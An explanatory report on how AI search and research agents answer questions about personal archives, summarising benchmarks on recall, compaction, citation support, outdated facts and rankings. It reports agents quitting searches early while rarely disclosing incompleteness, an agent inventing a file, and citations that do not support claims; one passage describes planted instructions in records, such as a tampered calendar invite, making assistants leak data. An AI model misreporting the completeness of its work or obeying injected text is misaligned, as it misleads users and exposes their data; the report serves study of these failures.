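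### "Often", "many" and "a recurring theme"

A summary might say "You often worried about money, and your father's health was a recurring theme." Unless the system counted how often each subject appears in the records, "often" and "recurring" reflect how prominent the subjects were in the text the model read last. In the batch example, that text mentioned the father and the house move equally often. GraphRAG prioritises entities with many links when it fills a summary, so a cousin who knows everybody may get more space than a worry the user confided to one friend.

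Citations don't show how common a theme is. GraphRAG's answers cite the community summaries behind each claim, and when Hossain and Sarıyüce had a model check the citations on 25 questions per collection, the citations supported about 89% of the claims. But five citations after "you often worried about money" show only that the worry existed, not whether the archive contains five such records or five hundred.

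Even with a count, "often" can mean different things. The table gives invented figures for three worries in the example year.

| Worry | Records | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's health | 120 | 85 | 12 |
| Money | 60 | 9 | 3 |
| House move | 40 | 12 | 1 |

More records are about money than about the move, but money came up on fewer days because most of its records are messages from a few long evening chats. Money came up in three separate months, so it is arguably a recurring theme, while the move was a single episode. Only the father's health is frequent by every measure. If the system shows these figures, the user can decide what counts as frequent.

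### Attaching counts to themes

To get such figures, a system can use a summary or a set of groups only to suggest themes, and then go back to the records:

1. It turns each suggested theme into a condition that a reader could check on a single record. "Money" is too vague, because it would include every bank newsletter. "The user expresses worry about their own finances" is much better.
2. A model checks every record from the year against each condition, as the semantic filters in the previous section do. A record can meet several conditions or none.
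3. Ordinary code counts the matching records, and the days and months on which they fall.
4. The model reads the records that express some worry but match no theme. If several share a subject, the system adds it as a theme and checks all the records again.

The last step can recover a worry that the first summaries left out. In the batch example, once the system had set aside the records about money and the move, the 120 records about the father would stand out among the rest.

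The accuracy of the counts depends on the filter. If it finds 90% of the relevant records and wrongly accepts 2% of the others, the count for the house move will be about 83 instead of 40. The user should therefore be able to open the matching records, and themes with small counts need the most checking.

The counts also depend on how finely the system divides the themes. If it merged money and the house move into "practical worries", the new theme would have up to 100 records, close to the number for the father's health. Someone who asks whether they worried more this year than last needs both years counted in the same way, because a system that makes up new themes each time could report a change when only its categories had changed.

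## How do research agents search private files, and how often are they right?

A research agent can do work such as checking records against a list of themes, from planning the search to writing the report. Deep-research tools and coding agents both work roughly this way. They search far more thoroughly than one round of top-k retrieval, but the model also chooses what to open, what to write down and when to stop, and it can miss records at each of these steps.

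### One question through the loop

Suppose an agent receives the question about meals with friends. Designs vary, but most agents go through something like these steps:

1. The agent plans. It has to find out who the friends are, look for meals with each of them, merge duplicates and count. A plan that leaves out the chat app misses every meal recorded only there.
2. It searches, with queries such as "dinner with Ana". Each search returns a limited number of results.
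3. It opens some of the results. It may have only a title and a line of text to go on, and an entry that reads "Ana, 7pm" may not look worth opening.
4. It takes notes, because the full records would soon fill its context window. A note that reads "several dinners with Ana in spring" is useless for counting.
5. It decides whether to search again or stop.
6. It writes the answer, often from its notes instead of the records.

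The agent built for *DRBench* (2025), a test on company files, is typical. It saves what it reads in a searchable store, looks for gaps, plans new searches to fill them, and repeats this for up to 15 rounds. The part that writes the report then searches the store, so a saved record can still be missing from the report if that last search doesn't retrieve it.

### Deciding when to stop

An agent's search results don't show how many relevant records it has yet to find, so it has to judge when to stop searching. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), which tests agents on the public web, describes judging completeness as perhaps the most critical ability that agents need to develop.

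The agents in *MExAS* had to find every matching document in large public collections, but they often stopped far too early. The two agents built on Codex (running GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) found 80% and 84% of the relevant documents when they searched a tenth of each collection, but 48% and 53% when they searched the full collections. They didn't read more as the collections grew. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol searched for contradictions among 290,956 short documents by writing search rules in code and adjusting them after looking at samples of the matches. It found 18% of the contradictions, and 99% of the documents never appeared in its context.

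Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among dozens of sub-agents, separate model sessions that each read one part. This kept its recall at 81% on the full collections, but the sub-agents' accuracy depends on their instructions. When the task was to find clinical notes with errors, Opus 5.5 told its sub-agents to expect errors in about half the notes, although fewer than 4% had one. They found nearly all the errors, but about half the notes they flagged had none. An agent that told its sub-agents to expect a meal in every second record would probably overcount meals in the same way.

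A simple program found almost as many relevant documents as Opus 5.5 by passing everything to GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, with no option to stop early. On half-size collections, it found 80.8% of the relevant documents, compared with 81.9%, and cost $29 instead of $317. Its precision was lower, at 44% compared with 61%, so a stronger model would have to check the documents it flagged.

The agents differed in how often their final messages disclosed that a search might be incomplete. The Codex agents did not acknowledge that their search wasn't exhaustive in 184 of 200 runs. Opus 5.5 warned that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned some limitation in another 27. A user therefore can't infer much from the absence of a warning, and would do better to check how many records the agent opened.

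The number of searches is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right, since an agent may keep searching because it can't find the documents it needs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares different agents on the same 830 questions. On questions that only some agents answered correctly, the successful agents made 14 fewer searches on average, yet their recall of the necessary documents was 54 percentage points higher.

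### What compressed notes leave out

During a long search, an agent may have to replace its history with a summary, a step called compaction. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 200 tasks in web search, programming and office work, all of which an agent had solved three times out of three. They interrupted a successful run partway, had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the highest of the 12. The test is strict because the agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed.

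The agent did worst on the web searches when compaction came late, completing 35% of them if it happened three-quarters of the way through, compared with 53% if it happened a quarter of the way through. On programming tasks, later compaction raised the completion rate from 64% to 86%, partly because finished code was already saved on disk. An agent that counts meals can get some of the same protection by saving a file with one row per meal and a link to each record, so that the list doesn't depend on what a summary includes.

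Chen and colleagues found that bad summaries cause failure in two ways. If a summary omits finished work, the agent tends to repeat that work until it runs out of steps. If a summary presents a tentative finding as settled, the agent is more likely to stop early. For a count, the second is probably worse, because a note that reads "chats checked", written after the agent had read only January's, would end the search with no sign of a problem. Summarising on a fixed schedule is also risky. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a case where a scheduled summary erased four facts the agent had already verified, and the model had to guess.

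### HippoCamp: three personal computers

Those tests used public data or office tasks, but *HippoCamp* (2026) uses personal files. Yang, Tian and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people and combined the files of selected participants into three composite computers, each with an invented owner: Bei, a student who creates content; Adam, a legal executive; and Victoria, a senior financial analyst. The computers hold over 2,000 files in total (42.4 GB), including emails, calendars, photos, videos and voice memos.

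Some of the 581 questions are factual and concern what particular files record, such as which class a set of notes comes from. The rest are profiling questions about the owner's habits, preferences and plans, and usually require evidence from many files. Profiling questions are closer to the questions in this report. One example, from *MyPCBench* (2026), a later test on a simulated computer, is finding the restaurant the user orders from every Friday.

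The table shows the share of answers that a model judge, GPT-4o, accepted as correct. The last two columns give the factual scores for the easiest and hardest computers.

| System | Profiling | Factual | Factual, Adam | Factual, Bei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's agent mode | 48.3% | 62.8% | 90.3% | 31.2% |
| Agent with a command line, GPT-5.2 (2025) | 30.0% | 48.2% | 59.2% | 29.8% |
| Agent with a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 20.0% | 38.7% | 55.3% | 24.2% |
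| Standard RAG | 26.7% | 30.2% | 42.7% | 24.2% |
| Search-R1, a model trained to search | 5.0% | 25.3% | 28.2% | 23.7% |

The profiling scores are consistent with a test of 20 such questions per person, in which case 48.3% would be 29 correct answers out of 60. With so few questions, chance alone could move the figure by about ten points.

The difference between Adam and Bei is much larger than that. Adam has mostly formal documents with clear names and roles. About two-thirds of Bei's files are images, video or audio, and her social life involves many people whom an agent can confuse. Many real archives, with their family chats and holiday photos, are probably more like Bei's than Adam's. ChatGPT's agent mode took 10 to 15 minutes for many questions, and its answers were often incomplete or lacked file references, so the researchers had to run it again.

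Yang and colleagues labelled each question with the abilities it requires: search (locating the right files), perception (extracting what a document, photo or recording contains) and reasoning (combining the evidence). They conclude that perception is the most general bottleneck. They report that ChatGPT's agent mode correctly answered 28.5% of the profiling questions that require perception, compared with 56.5% of those that require search and 55.8% of those that require reasoning.

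However, this breakdown seems to swap the two kinds of question. Search-R1 scored 5.0% on profiling questions in the main results, but the breakdown lists that score under factual questions. If the two are swapped, perception was the weak point on factual questions, and combining the evidence was the main difficulty on profiling questions, where the agent scored 49.1% for search, 55.5% for perception and 33.8% for reasoning. The search, perception and reasoning labels also describe what a question requires, so they are only indirect evidence of where an agent went wrong.

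One example of these failures involved a question about what the owner usually does each week for their health. The evidence was in calendar events, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails.

- Standard RAG retrieved Walmart's 2017 annual report and concluded that there was no relevant evidence.
- Search-R1 gave generic health advice.
- The agent with GPT-5.2 invented a file called "Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt", then reported that it couldn't open it.
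- ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records and described the routine of the owner's pet.

The last answer is the most worrying for someone who checks sources, because the cited files would exist and describe a weekly routine. None of the tested systems had a final step that checked the answer against its evidence. Such a step might have caught the mistake about the pet if it checked whose routine the files described.

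### DRBench: facts planted in company files

DRBench measures how many important facts reach a finished report. Its 100 tasks concern invented companies, and a typical question is how a grocery chain can use a new food-safety rule to win customers' trust. Researchers at ServiceNow and several universities planted the relevant facts in emails, chats, slides, spreadsheets and documents, along with distractors, which are plausible facts that don't help answer the question. Other facts come from public web pages, and there are 1,093 facts in all.

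A model judge measured the share of planted facts that the report included (recall), the share of statements that their cited sources supported (factuality), and the share of distractors that the report left out. The judge read at most five more statements than there were planted facts, so that an agent couldn't score well by copying out every file.

| Agent | Recall | Factuality | Distractors avoided |
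|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, GPT-5 (2025) | 42.0% | 83.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini | 40.9% | 81.3% | 96.4% |
| Perplexity | 34.2% | 76.1% | 96.1% |
| DRBench's agent, GPT-5, files supplied directly | 38.9% | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| DRBench's agent, GPT-5, files inside apps | 36.5% | 72.1% | 93.2% |

Even the best report contained well under half of the facts. A reader would have trouble noticing what was missing, since most of the report's statements were supported and almost none were distractors. The judge also gave these reports an average of 93 out of 100 across six quality ratings, including one for completeness.

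The recall figures may be a little harsh. A statement that 85% of a shop's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts scored zero because it left out the date, the second quarter of 2024. The web facts also lower the total, because DRBench's own agent failed to find them whichever model it used. For instance, it searched for "food safety best practices" when it needed the text of a particular regulation.

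### HERB: 39,190 company records

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HERB, a larger test from Salesforce that uses data from a simulated software company with 530 employees and 30 products. The data contains 39,190 items, mostly chat messages, with some documents, meeting transcripts and code changes. HERB has 815 questions that can be answered from these records and 699 that can't.

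The best agent used GPT-4o (2024) and averaged 33 out of 100 on the answerable questions. Standard RAG methods reached at most 21. The same test with Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) helps to separate the search from the reading, because Choubey and colleagues gave the model progressively more help:

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Search tools for the whole company | 25 |
| Search tools for the records of the right product | 42 |
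| All the records of the right product | 77 |
| Only the records needed for the answer | 86 |

Most of the loss disappeared when the model received all of the right product's records. Telling it only which product to search helped less. The equivalent in a personal archive would be to select one year's files by date and have a model read all of them.

Choubey and colleagues also read 50 of the GPT-4o agent's runs. The agent tended to rely on the first result it retrieved, and in 21 of the runs it used only a general text search, although it had eight other tools for looking up people, customers, links and code changes.

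Models still made some errors even when they received only the right records. To find the customer with the most active bugs, a model had to list all reported bugs, remove those with a fix, and put back any that customers had reopened. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 counted only the reopened ones.

### Questions that the files can't answer

People also ask about things that never happened or that they never recorded, and the right reply is then that the archive has no record of them. Agents recognised between 6% (with o4-mini) and 64% (with Gemini 2.5 Flash) of HERB's unanswerable questions. A high score on these questions doesn't by itself show that an agent is reliable, since a model given no documents recognised 89% of them but could answer almost none of the other questions.

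Newer models do better. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) tested them in November on 140 questions about simulated research teams, with about 3,000 chat messages, 14 code repositories and 9 shared documents. The best system, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80% overall. It scored 90% on questions that had no answer or rested on a false premise, which required giving the right reason for not answering. GPT-6 Astra scored 60% overall and 54% on those questions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 19% on them in the same tool.

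Li and colleagues found that when a question has a false premise, GPT models often give a definite answer first and correct the premise only at the end. GPT-6 Astra did so on 25% of these questions, compared with 8% for Opus 5.5. Suppose a user asks how their dinner with Ben in May went, but their only dinner that month was with Carla. A reply that begins "It went well" and names Carla only in the last line is easy to misread.

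Li and colleagues also found that agents scored about 8 points higher on average when given the exported chats as ordinary files instead of through search tools. With the files, the agents read more of the conversations in full, and Opus 5.5 cost less than half as much. People may therefore get better answers by exporting their messages than by connecting an account, though they would have to keep the copy safe and up to date.

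### Good plans, poor execution

A better plan doesn't necessarily make a search more complete. When DRBench's agent used GPT-5 and wrote a detailed research plan first, its recall rose only from 36.5% to 37.5%, and its factuality fell from 72% to 62%.

In *Deep Research is the New Analytics System*, Russo and Kraska (2025) argue that agents are good at writing plans but often carry them out badly. In their example, an agent has 132 files of statistics on fraud and identity theft, and must divide the number of identity theft reports in 2024 by the number in 2001. One file contains both numbers. The agent may sensibly plan to read every file until it finds the right one, then give up after the fourth or fifth. Agents also take shortcuts, such as searching for keywords when the task requires reading.

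One likely reason is that the model can write a plan in a single reply, but carrying it out may take hundreds of repetitive steps, and the model can stop after any of them. A loop in ordinary program code reaches the 132nd file as reliably as the first.

Semantic operators supply such a loop by asking a model whether each record meets the same condition. But they do poorly on the identity theft question because they judge each file on its own. Several files contain figures for 2024, and picking the right one requires comparing them. Russo and Kraska therefore combined semantic operators with an agent that explores the files and decides what it needs. When a step requires judging many records, the agent writes a short program of semantic operators. An optimiser then makes the program cheaper to run, for example by choosing smaller models for some steps and skipping records that an earlier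 filter rejected.

On the identity theft question, the system's answer was off by 0.02% on average over three runs. An ordinary agent was off by 28%, often because it calculated the ratio from the wrong files. A handwritten program of semantic operators was off by 17%. It found the right ratio every time, but in two runs it also returned a second, wrong one.

The second test is closer to searching a personal archive. Each system had to search 250 emails from the energy company Enron and find all those that discussed certain business transactions firsthand. All the systems used GPT-4o.

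| System | Recall | Precision | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that can list and read files | 46% | 89% | $0.08 | 37 seconds |
| The same agent with semantic operators | 97% | 100% | $3.76 | 33 minutes |
| Russo and Kraska's system | 97% | 100% | $0.87 | 9 minutes |

The F1 score rose from 50.5% for the ordinary agent to 98.7% for both of the others, so the gain in quality came from having a model read every email. The optimiser cut the cost by 77% and the time by 73% compared with the agent that ran semantic operators without optimisation, but the system still cost about eleven times as much as the ordinary agent. At the same cost per email, searching the 2,400 records from one year of the example archive would cost about $8, which seems reasonable for finding the other half of the relevant records. But the evidence consists of two questions with three runs each, and "first-hand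 discussion of a transaction" may be easier to recognise than a passing mention of a meal.

### Inspecting the plan in Carnot

Even an agent that reads every record can apply the wrong condition to all of them. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows the user its plan before running anything. The system lists the steps it proposes, such as a filter, an extraction and a count, with a plain description of each. The user can correct the plan in a chat or open it as a notebook, where each step has its own cell showing the instruction given to the model and the step's input and output data.

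In the paper's example, an analyst wants to know the main complaints in a set of product reviews. The analyst notices that the proposed filter uses only the star ratings and tells Carnot to include the written comments. If the user finds a mistake after some steps have run, they can edit the cell that contains it, and Carnot keeps the results of earlier steps that the edit doesn't affect. The user can also set limits on cost and time, which Carnot tries to meet by switching to cheaper or faster models.

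For the question about friends, the archive's owner could see before paying for the search that a filter covers calendar titles but not chat messages. They could also run the filter, check some of the records it rejected, and find the one that says "thanks for last night". But Carnot doesn't guarantee that a plan is correct, and Russo and colleagues report no measurements of accuracy or cost, so it is unclear how many such mistakes people would catch.

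## Why do written answers say things the records do not support?

A system can follow a sound plan, find all the right records and still give a wrong answer, because a language model has to turn those records into sentences. The model selects what to mention and infers whom and what each record refers to. It may also connect the records with details that none of them contain.

Suppose a system has found every record of a meal with a friend in the example archive. Its answer could still go wrong in these ways:

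- It leaves out evidence. Ana came to four dinners in December, but the answer describes the friendship as fading after the summer.
- It merges two people with one name. The user has a friend called Ben and a colleague called Ben, and the answer credits the friend with both men's dinners.
- It reports a plan as an event. Carla's email proposes a picnic in June, no later record mentions it, and the answer lists it among the year's meals.
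- It gives an old fact as current. Ben wrote in February that he had stopped eating meat, and in October he praised a steak. The answer calls him a vegetarian.
- It smooths over a conflict. Two messages about one dinner put the bill at £80 and £95, and the answer gives £80 without mentioning the other figure.
- It fills a gap from general knowledge. A calendar entry reads "Ana's birthday, 7pm", and the answer mentions a cake.
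- It cites a record that doesn't support the sentence. The answer states that Ben paid in May and links to an email in which he only chose the restaurant.

An invented cake does little harm, but crediting one Ben with the other's dinners can change the answer to "with whom most?"

### Apple's notification summaries

These mistakes can occur without a large archive. Apple's notification summaries condensed a few alerts at a time, with no search involved. Willison (2024) reported that the feature had turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of a health insurance executive, and he had not shot himself. A New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". According to ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*, users of the BBC Sport app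 saw a summary stating that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the story was about a different player.

The Netanyahu summary reported a step towards an arrest as the arrest itself, just as an answer might report a dinner invitation as a dinner that took place. The Nadal summary attributed one person's news to someone else. Willison understood that the feature used a small model running on the phone, so these errors are a poor guide to how often today's large models make similar ones.

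The BBC complained in December 2024. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* notes that the false headlines appeared alongside the BBC's logo, so readers would naturally have blamed the BBC. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3, and told Silicon Republic (2025) that it would bring them back after improving them.

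Apple also changed how the remaining summaries work. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* reports that a new notice warns people who turn the feature on that it is still in testing and may produce unexpected results. Users could now turn summaries off for an app from the lock screen, and Brome (2025), in *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News*, adds that Apple put the summaries in italics. The italics identify machine-written text but don't mark the errors in it. The suspension did not cover messages from friends, where only the recipient sees a false summary and no broadcaster would complain about it.

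### Facts from outside the records

Tests that give a model the relevant document can measure how closely the model's answer follows that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports scores for long answers that had to rely on a supplied document, with other models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74%, GPT-5 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 69%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and GPT-5.1 50%. Newer models didn't always do better, since GPT-5.1 scored below GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

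Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 47 scientific questions. Each question came with ten papers, some of them irrelevant. 90% of GPT-5.5's citations and all of Opus 4.7's went to relevant papers, but a model judge found support anywhere in the ten papers for only about 55% of either model's claims. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models wrote mostly from general knowledge. For Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model that received only selected passages, the figure was 74%.

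*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) found far fewer outside facts when it tested agents that explored databases, including company reports and hospital records. On average, 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's findings contained a fact that the agent couldn't have derived from the data, and for most models the figure was zero. However, this check counted only outside facts that were true, so it would have missed an invented one. The agents also had instructions to keep to patterns in the data, whereas Michaels and Johnson asked for a synthesis of the relevant passages. Both differences probably contribute to the gap between the two results.

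A model's general knowledge of what usually happens at dinners can override a record of an unusual one. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues hid pairs of facts in long book texts and asked questions that required both (*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, October 2026). When the second fact contradicted common knowledge, GPT-OSS-120B's share of correct answers fell from 28% to 8% and GLM-5.2's from 79% to 72%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly accurate. In an archive, a weaker model might read that Ana made a shepherd's pie with lentils and still report that she served lamb.

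### Citations that don't support the sentence

Links to the records make an answer look reliable, and most of them lead to something relevant. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web, then retrieved the pages the reports cited. A model judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for six of the 14 models.

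| Model | Cited page on topic | Cited page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 87% | 39% |

Support for the agents' claims fell as they did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages stayed on topic throughout, so a user who only glanced at the links would not notice the decline. This is a problem for questions that require hundreds of records.

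The scores may be somewhat harsh because, when several sentences preceded one citation, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the last. Other audits found higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 study of false references, cites a 2025 test in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

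Errors tend to enter when a model combines several sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences through three open-source research agents, each made up of several model sessions that pass text to one another. Of the statements that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 59% in the finished reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 29% in those from MS-Agent and 7% in those from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model.

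In AI-Q, 4% of the extracts from single documents had a fault, compared with 62% of sentences in summaries of everything a search had returned and 71% of sentences in the research notes written from those summaries. These faults include missing citations as well as false statements. A model judged the text, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

The faults also differed between systems. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a real source, while MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own notes. In a personal archive, a link to the system's "notes on dinners with Ana" wouldn't help someone check a count of those dinners. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example of Gemini 2.5 Pro citing a web address that didn't exist. That fault is easy to catch in a personal archive, because ordinary code can confirm that every cited record exists, but checking whether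 a record supports the sentence requires reading the record.

### Outdated facts

An archive keeps old facts alongside new ones, and people rarely say when an earlier message no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 400 invented chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The test includes direct questions about whether the old fact still holds, requests for help that wrongly assume it does, and requests for advice that depends on the change, such as a plan for this week's commute.

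| Type of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 81% | 22% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 22% | 2% |
| Asks for advice that depends on the change | 63% | 23% |
| All questions | 55% | 16% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing systems, usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but accepted it when the question assumed it was true. If Ben is no longer a vegetarian, "Is Ben still a vegetarian?" is therefore much more likely to get a correct answer than "Which vegetarian restaurants should I take Ben to?"

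A system can find the newer record and still answer wrongly. LightMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues ran with GPT-4o mini (2024), retrieved the newer statement in 78% of the cases where the question assumed the old fact, but it answered 99% of those cases wrongly.

A system can instead deal with outdated facts when it stores them. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, gave each changeable fact a label, such as "time of the meeting with Alex", and passed only the latest value under each label to the model. In their test on invented messages, no prompts contained an outdated value when the labels were correct, compared with 70% of prompts without labels. In another test, telling small models to trust the most recent line raised correct answers only from 63% to 65%, while removing the outdated lines raised them to 84%.

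The labels are hard to get right, though. When Deng and Sinchaisri had language models assign them, the models put between 13 and 93 messages under the wrong label. A wrong label can hide a fact that is still true, whereas a missing label leaves both values visible. On 32 questions from a public test of chat memory, models working without a list of possible labels gave the old and new versions of a fact the same label at most 6% of the time.

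Hiding old values is also wrong for many aggregate questions. If the user asks how often Ben ate meat last year, the system needs to account for his vegetarian months. It should keep each old value with the dates it applied, and drop only plans that never happened, such as a Friday dinner that moved to Saturday.

### People with the same name

Deng and Sinchaisri also measured how often facts about the wrong person reach the model. They combined ten long conversations, some of which had speakers with the same first name. For questions about these speakers, 54% of the prompts contained a statement from a namesake's conversation. Keeping only statements linked to the right participants' names reduced this to 30%, but the system couldn't distinguish two people who were both stored as "john".

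These figures describe what the model receives, and a good model may ignore text about the wrong John. An archive also has email addresses and phone numbers, which distinguish the two Bens when they write messages themselves, but not when Ana writes "Ben's coming too".

### Records that disagree

*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, the test with five sources about one invented person, shows that accuracy depends on knowing which source to trust. Its best prompted model answered 70% of the questions correctly. A statistical program that had learned each source's typical errors from examples with known answers reached 80%. Describing those errors to the language models in words raised their scores by 1 to 6 points.

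Following the majority of sources scored about 69%, while using the most reliable source for each type of question scored 77%. Following the majority can also go wrong in the example archive, where an invitation, a calendar entry and an automatic reminder may all stem from one plan but together outnumber the message that reads "sorry I couldn't make it last night". An owner has no set of known answers from which a program could learn which source is most reliable for each type of question, so a system that finds such a conflict would do better to show both versions than to pick the more common one.

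### Text that other people wrote

Much of a personal archive comes from other people, including strangers. A restaurant's newsletter may thank the user for a visit that never took place, and a friend may joke that they have had dinner together a hundred times this year. A model that treats every record as literally true will repeat these claims.

*RAG-Stress* (2026) tested fifteen systems on questions they had answered correctly without any documents. When the supplied passages contained a false answer, the systems sometimes adopted it. How often they did so differed by an average of 11 to 14 percentage points between a strict instruction and a softer one, and was highest when the false statement came at the end of the text. Unlike those questions, questions about a personal archive can't be answered without the records, so only other records can contradict a false one.

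A record can also contain instructions meant for the assistant, such as a request to disregard other messages. The model receives the user's question and the records together as text, and may follow instructions in either. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini Deep Research feature now taps into Gmail, Drive, and Chat* reports that researchers manipulated ChatGPT's deep research mode into leaking email data, and that a tampered calendar invitation caused Google's standard Gemini assistant to leak data. Such text could presumably also make an assistant leave out or misreport records. Showing who wrote each cited record helps users recognize false statements, because they can see, for example, that a claim about their own life comes from a newsletter.

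### Quoting before answering

A system can require the model to cite its evidence before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues numbered every line of a long text and asked models to give the supporting line numbers, then the answer. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points compared with asking for the answer alone, but it did not improve the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B.

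The evidence that models cite can still be incomplete. On questions that required two facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited one of them 65% of the time and the other 21% of the time, while GPT-5 cited them 95% and 99% of the time. Even an accurate quotation can leave doubt about whether an event happened. For example, "picnic with Carla on Saturday" could be quoted accurately from a plan that fell through.

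Giving the model original text instead of notes also helps. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with extracts from the sources, the share of citations that supported their statements rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of statements with adequate support rose from 65% to 70%. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information is easy to try and had almost the same effect on the share of statements with adequate support.

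### A second checking pass

Michaels and Johnson tested a system that dropped weak passages before Gemma 4 31B wrote the answer, then removed citations that didn't support the claims. The share of claims that the cited papers supported rose from 74% to 76%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 47 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nobody ran the same checks on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

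Removing a bad citation also leaves the unsupported sentence in place. A more useful check would delete or rewrite the claim that Ben paid in May. But a checker that reads only the cited records still can't detect that the answer omits four of Ana's dinners in December. To find those, it would have to compare the answer with all the records the system found.

### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when the evidence is thin, but it then also withholds some answers that would have been right. In the test with five sources, the statistical program gets about 803 of 1,000 questions right and 197 wrong if it has to answer them all. If it may decline, it answers 783, getting about 668 right and 115 wrong. Declining therefore avoids about 82 wrong answers but loses about 135 right ones. That is worthwhile for someone about to accuse Ben of never paying, but not for someone who is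 merely curious.

Language models rarely declined to answer when they had the option. The best prompted model declined fewer than 5% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 71%, only one percentage point higher than when it answered everything.

Simple rules can decline too many answerable questions. One of Deng and Sinchaisri's rules returned nothing unless the best record stood out from the others. It declined 95% of the questions that had no answer in the conversations, but also 74% of those that did. A rule tested on the invented messages declined all 60 unanswerable requests and only 0.2% of the answerable ones, but it relied on a list of the six kinds of fact those messages could contain, which real archives don't come with.

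Thin evidence may also result from a poor search. When Banerjee and colleagues gave models only retrieved passages from research papers, the models declined to answer 24–40% of answerable questions, compared with 13–18% when they received the full papers. A system should therefore search again before it declines. If the records then show how many dinners there were but not who paid, the system can give the number and decline only to say who paid.

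## When can a ranking drawn from the records be trusted?

When a user asks which friend they have shared the most meals with, a system can name the wrong one even if it finds most of the meals in the archive and describes each accurately. If two friends are nearly level, one missed meal can change the answer. Even a clear lead can disappear if the system misses a larger share of the leading friend's meals than of another friend's.

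### Ana, Ben and uneven recall

Suppose the user had 26 meals with Ana last year and 20 with Ben. Ana arranges meals by chat, in messages like "same place at eight?", and the system finds only 60% of her meals with the user. Ben sends calendar invitations, and the system finds 95% of his.

| Friend | Actual meals | Share found | Meals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 26 | 60% | about 16 |
| Ben | 20 | 95% | 19 |

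The system puts Ben first, although the user had six more meals with Ana. This error is mostly systematic. If each meal is found or missed independently of the others, Ben comes first about 86% of the time, and the two tie about 7% of the time.

A worse search could give a better ranking. With 60% recall for both friends, the system would find about 16 meals with Ana and 12 with Ben, and Ana would come first about four times in five. In general, if the true counts are n(Ana) and n(Ben) and the recalls are r(Ana) and r(Ben), the expected order reverses when

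r(Ana) / r(Ben) < n(Ben) / n(Ana).

Here the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 0.77. The closer the true counts are, the smaller the difference in recall that can reverse the ranking. If the user had 31 meals with Ana and 30 with Ben, recall of 92% for Ana's meals and 96% for Ben's would be enough to put Ben first.

High average recall doesn't prevent this. If these 46 meals are among the 200 in the example archive, no meal included both friends, and the system finds 95% of the other 154, then it finds about 181 of the 200 meals, or 90%. Someone who knew only that figure would have little reason to doubt that Ben came first. Dividing each count by its own recall would put Ana back in front, at about 27 to 20, but that requires separate recall estimates for chats and calendar entries, which sampling can provide.

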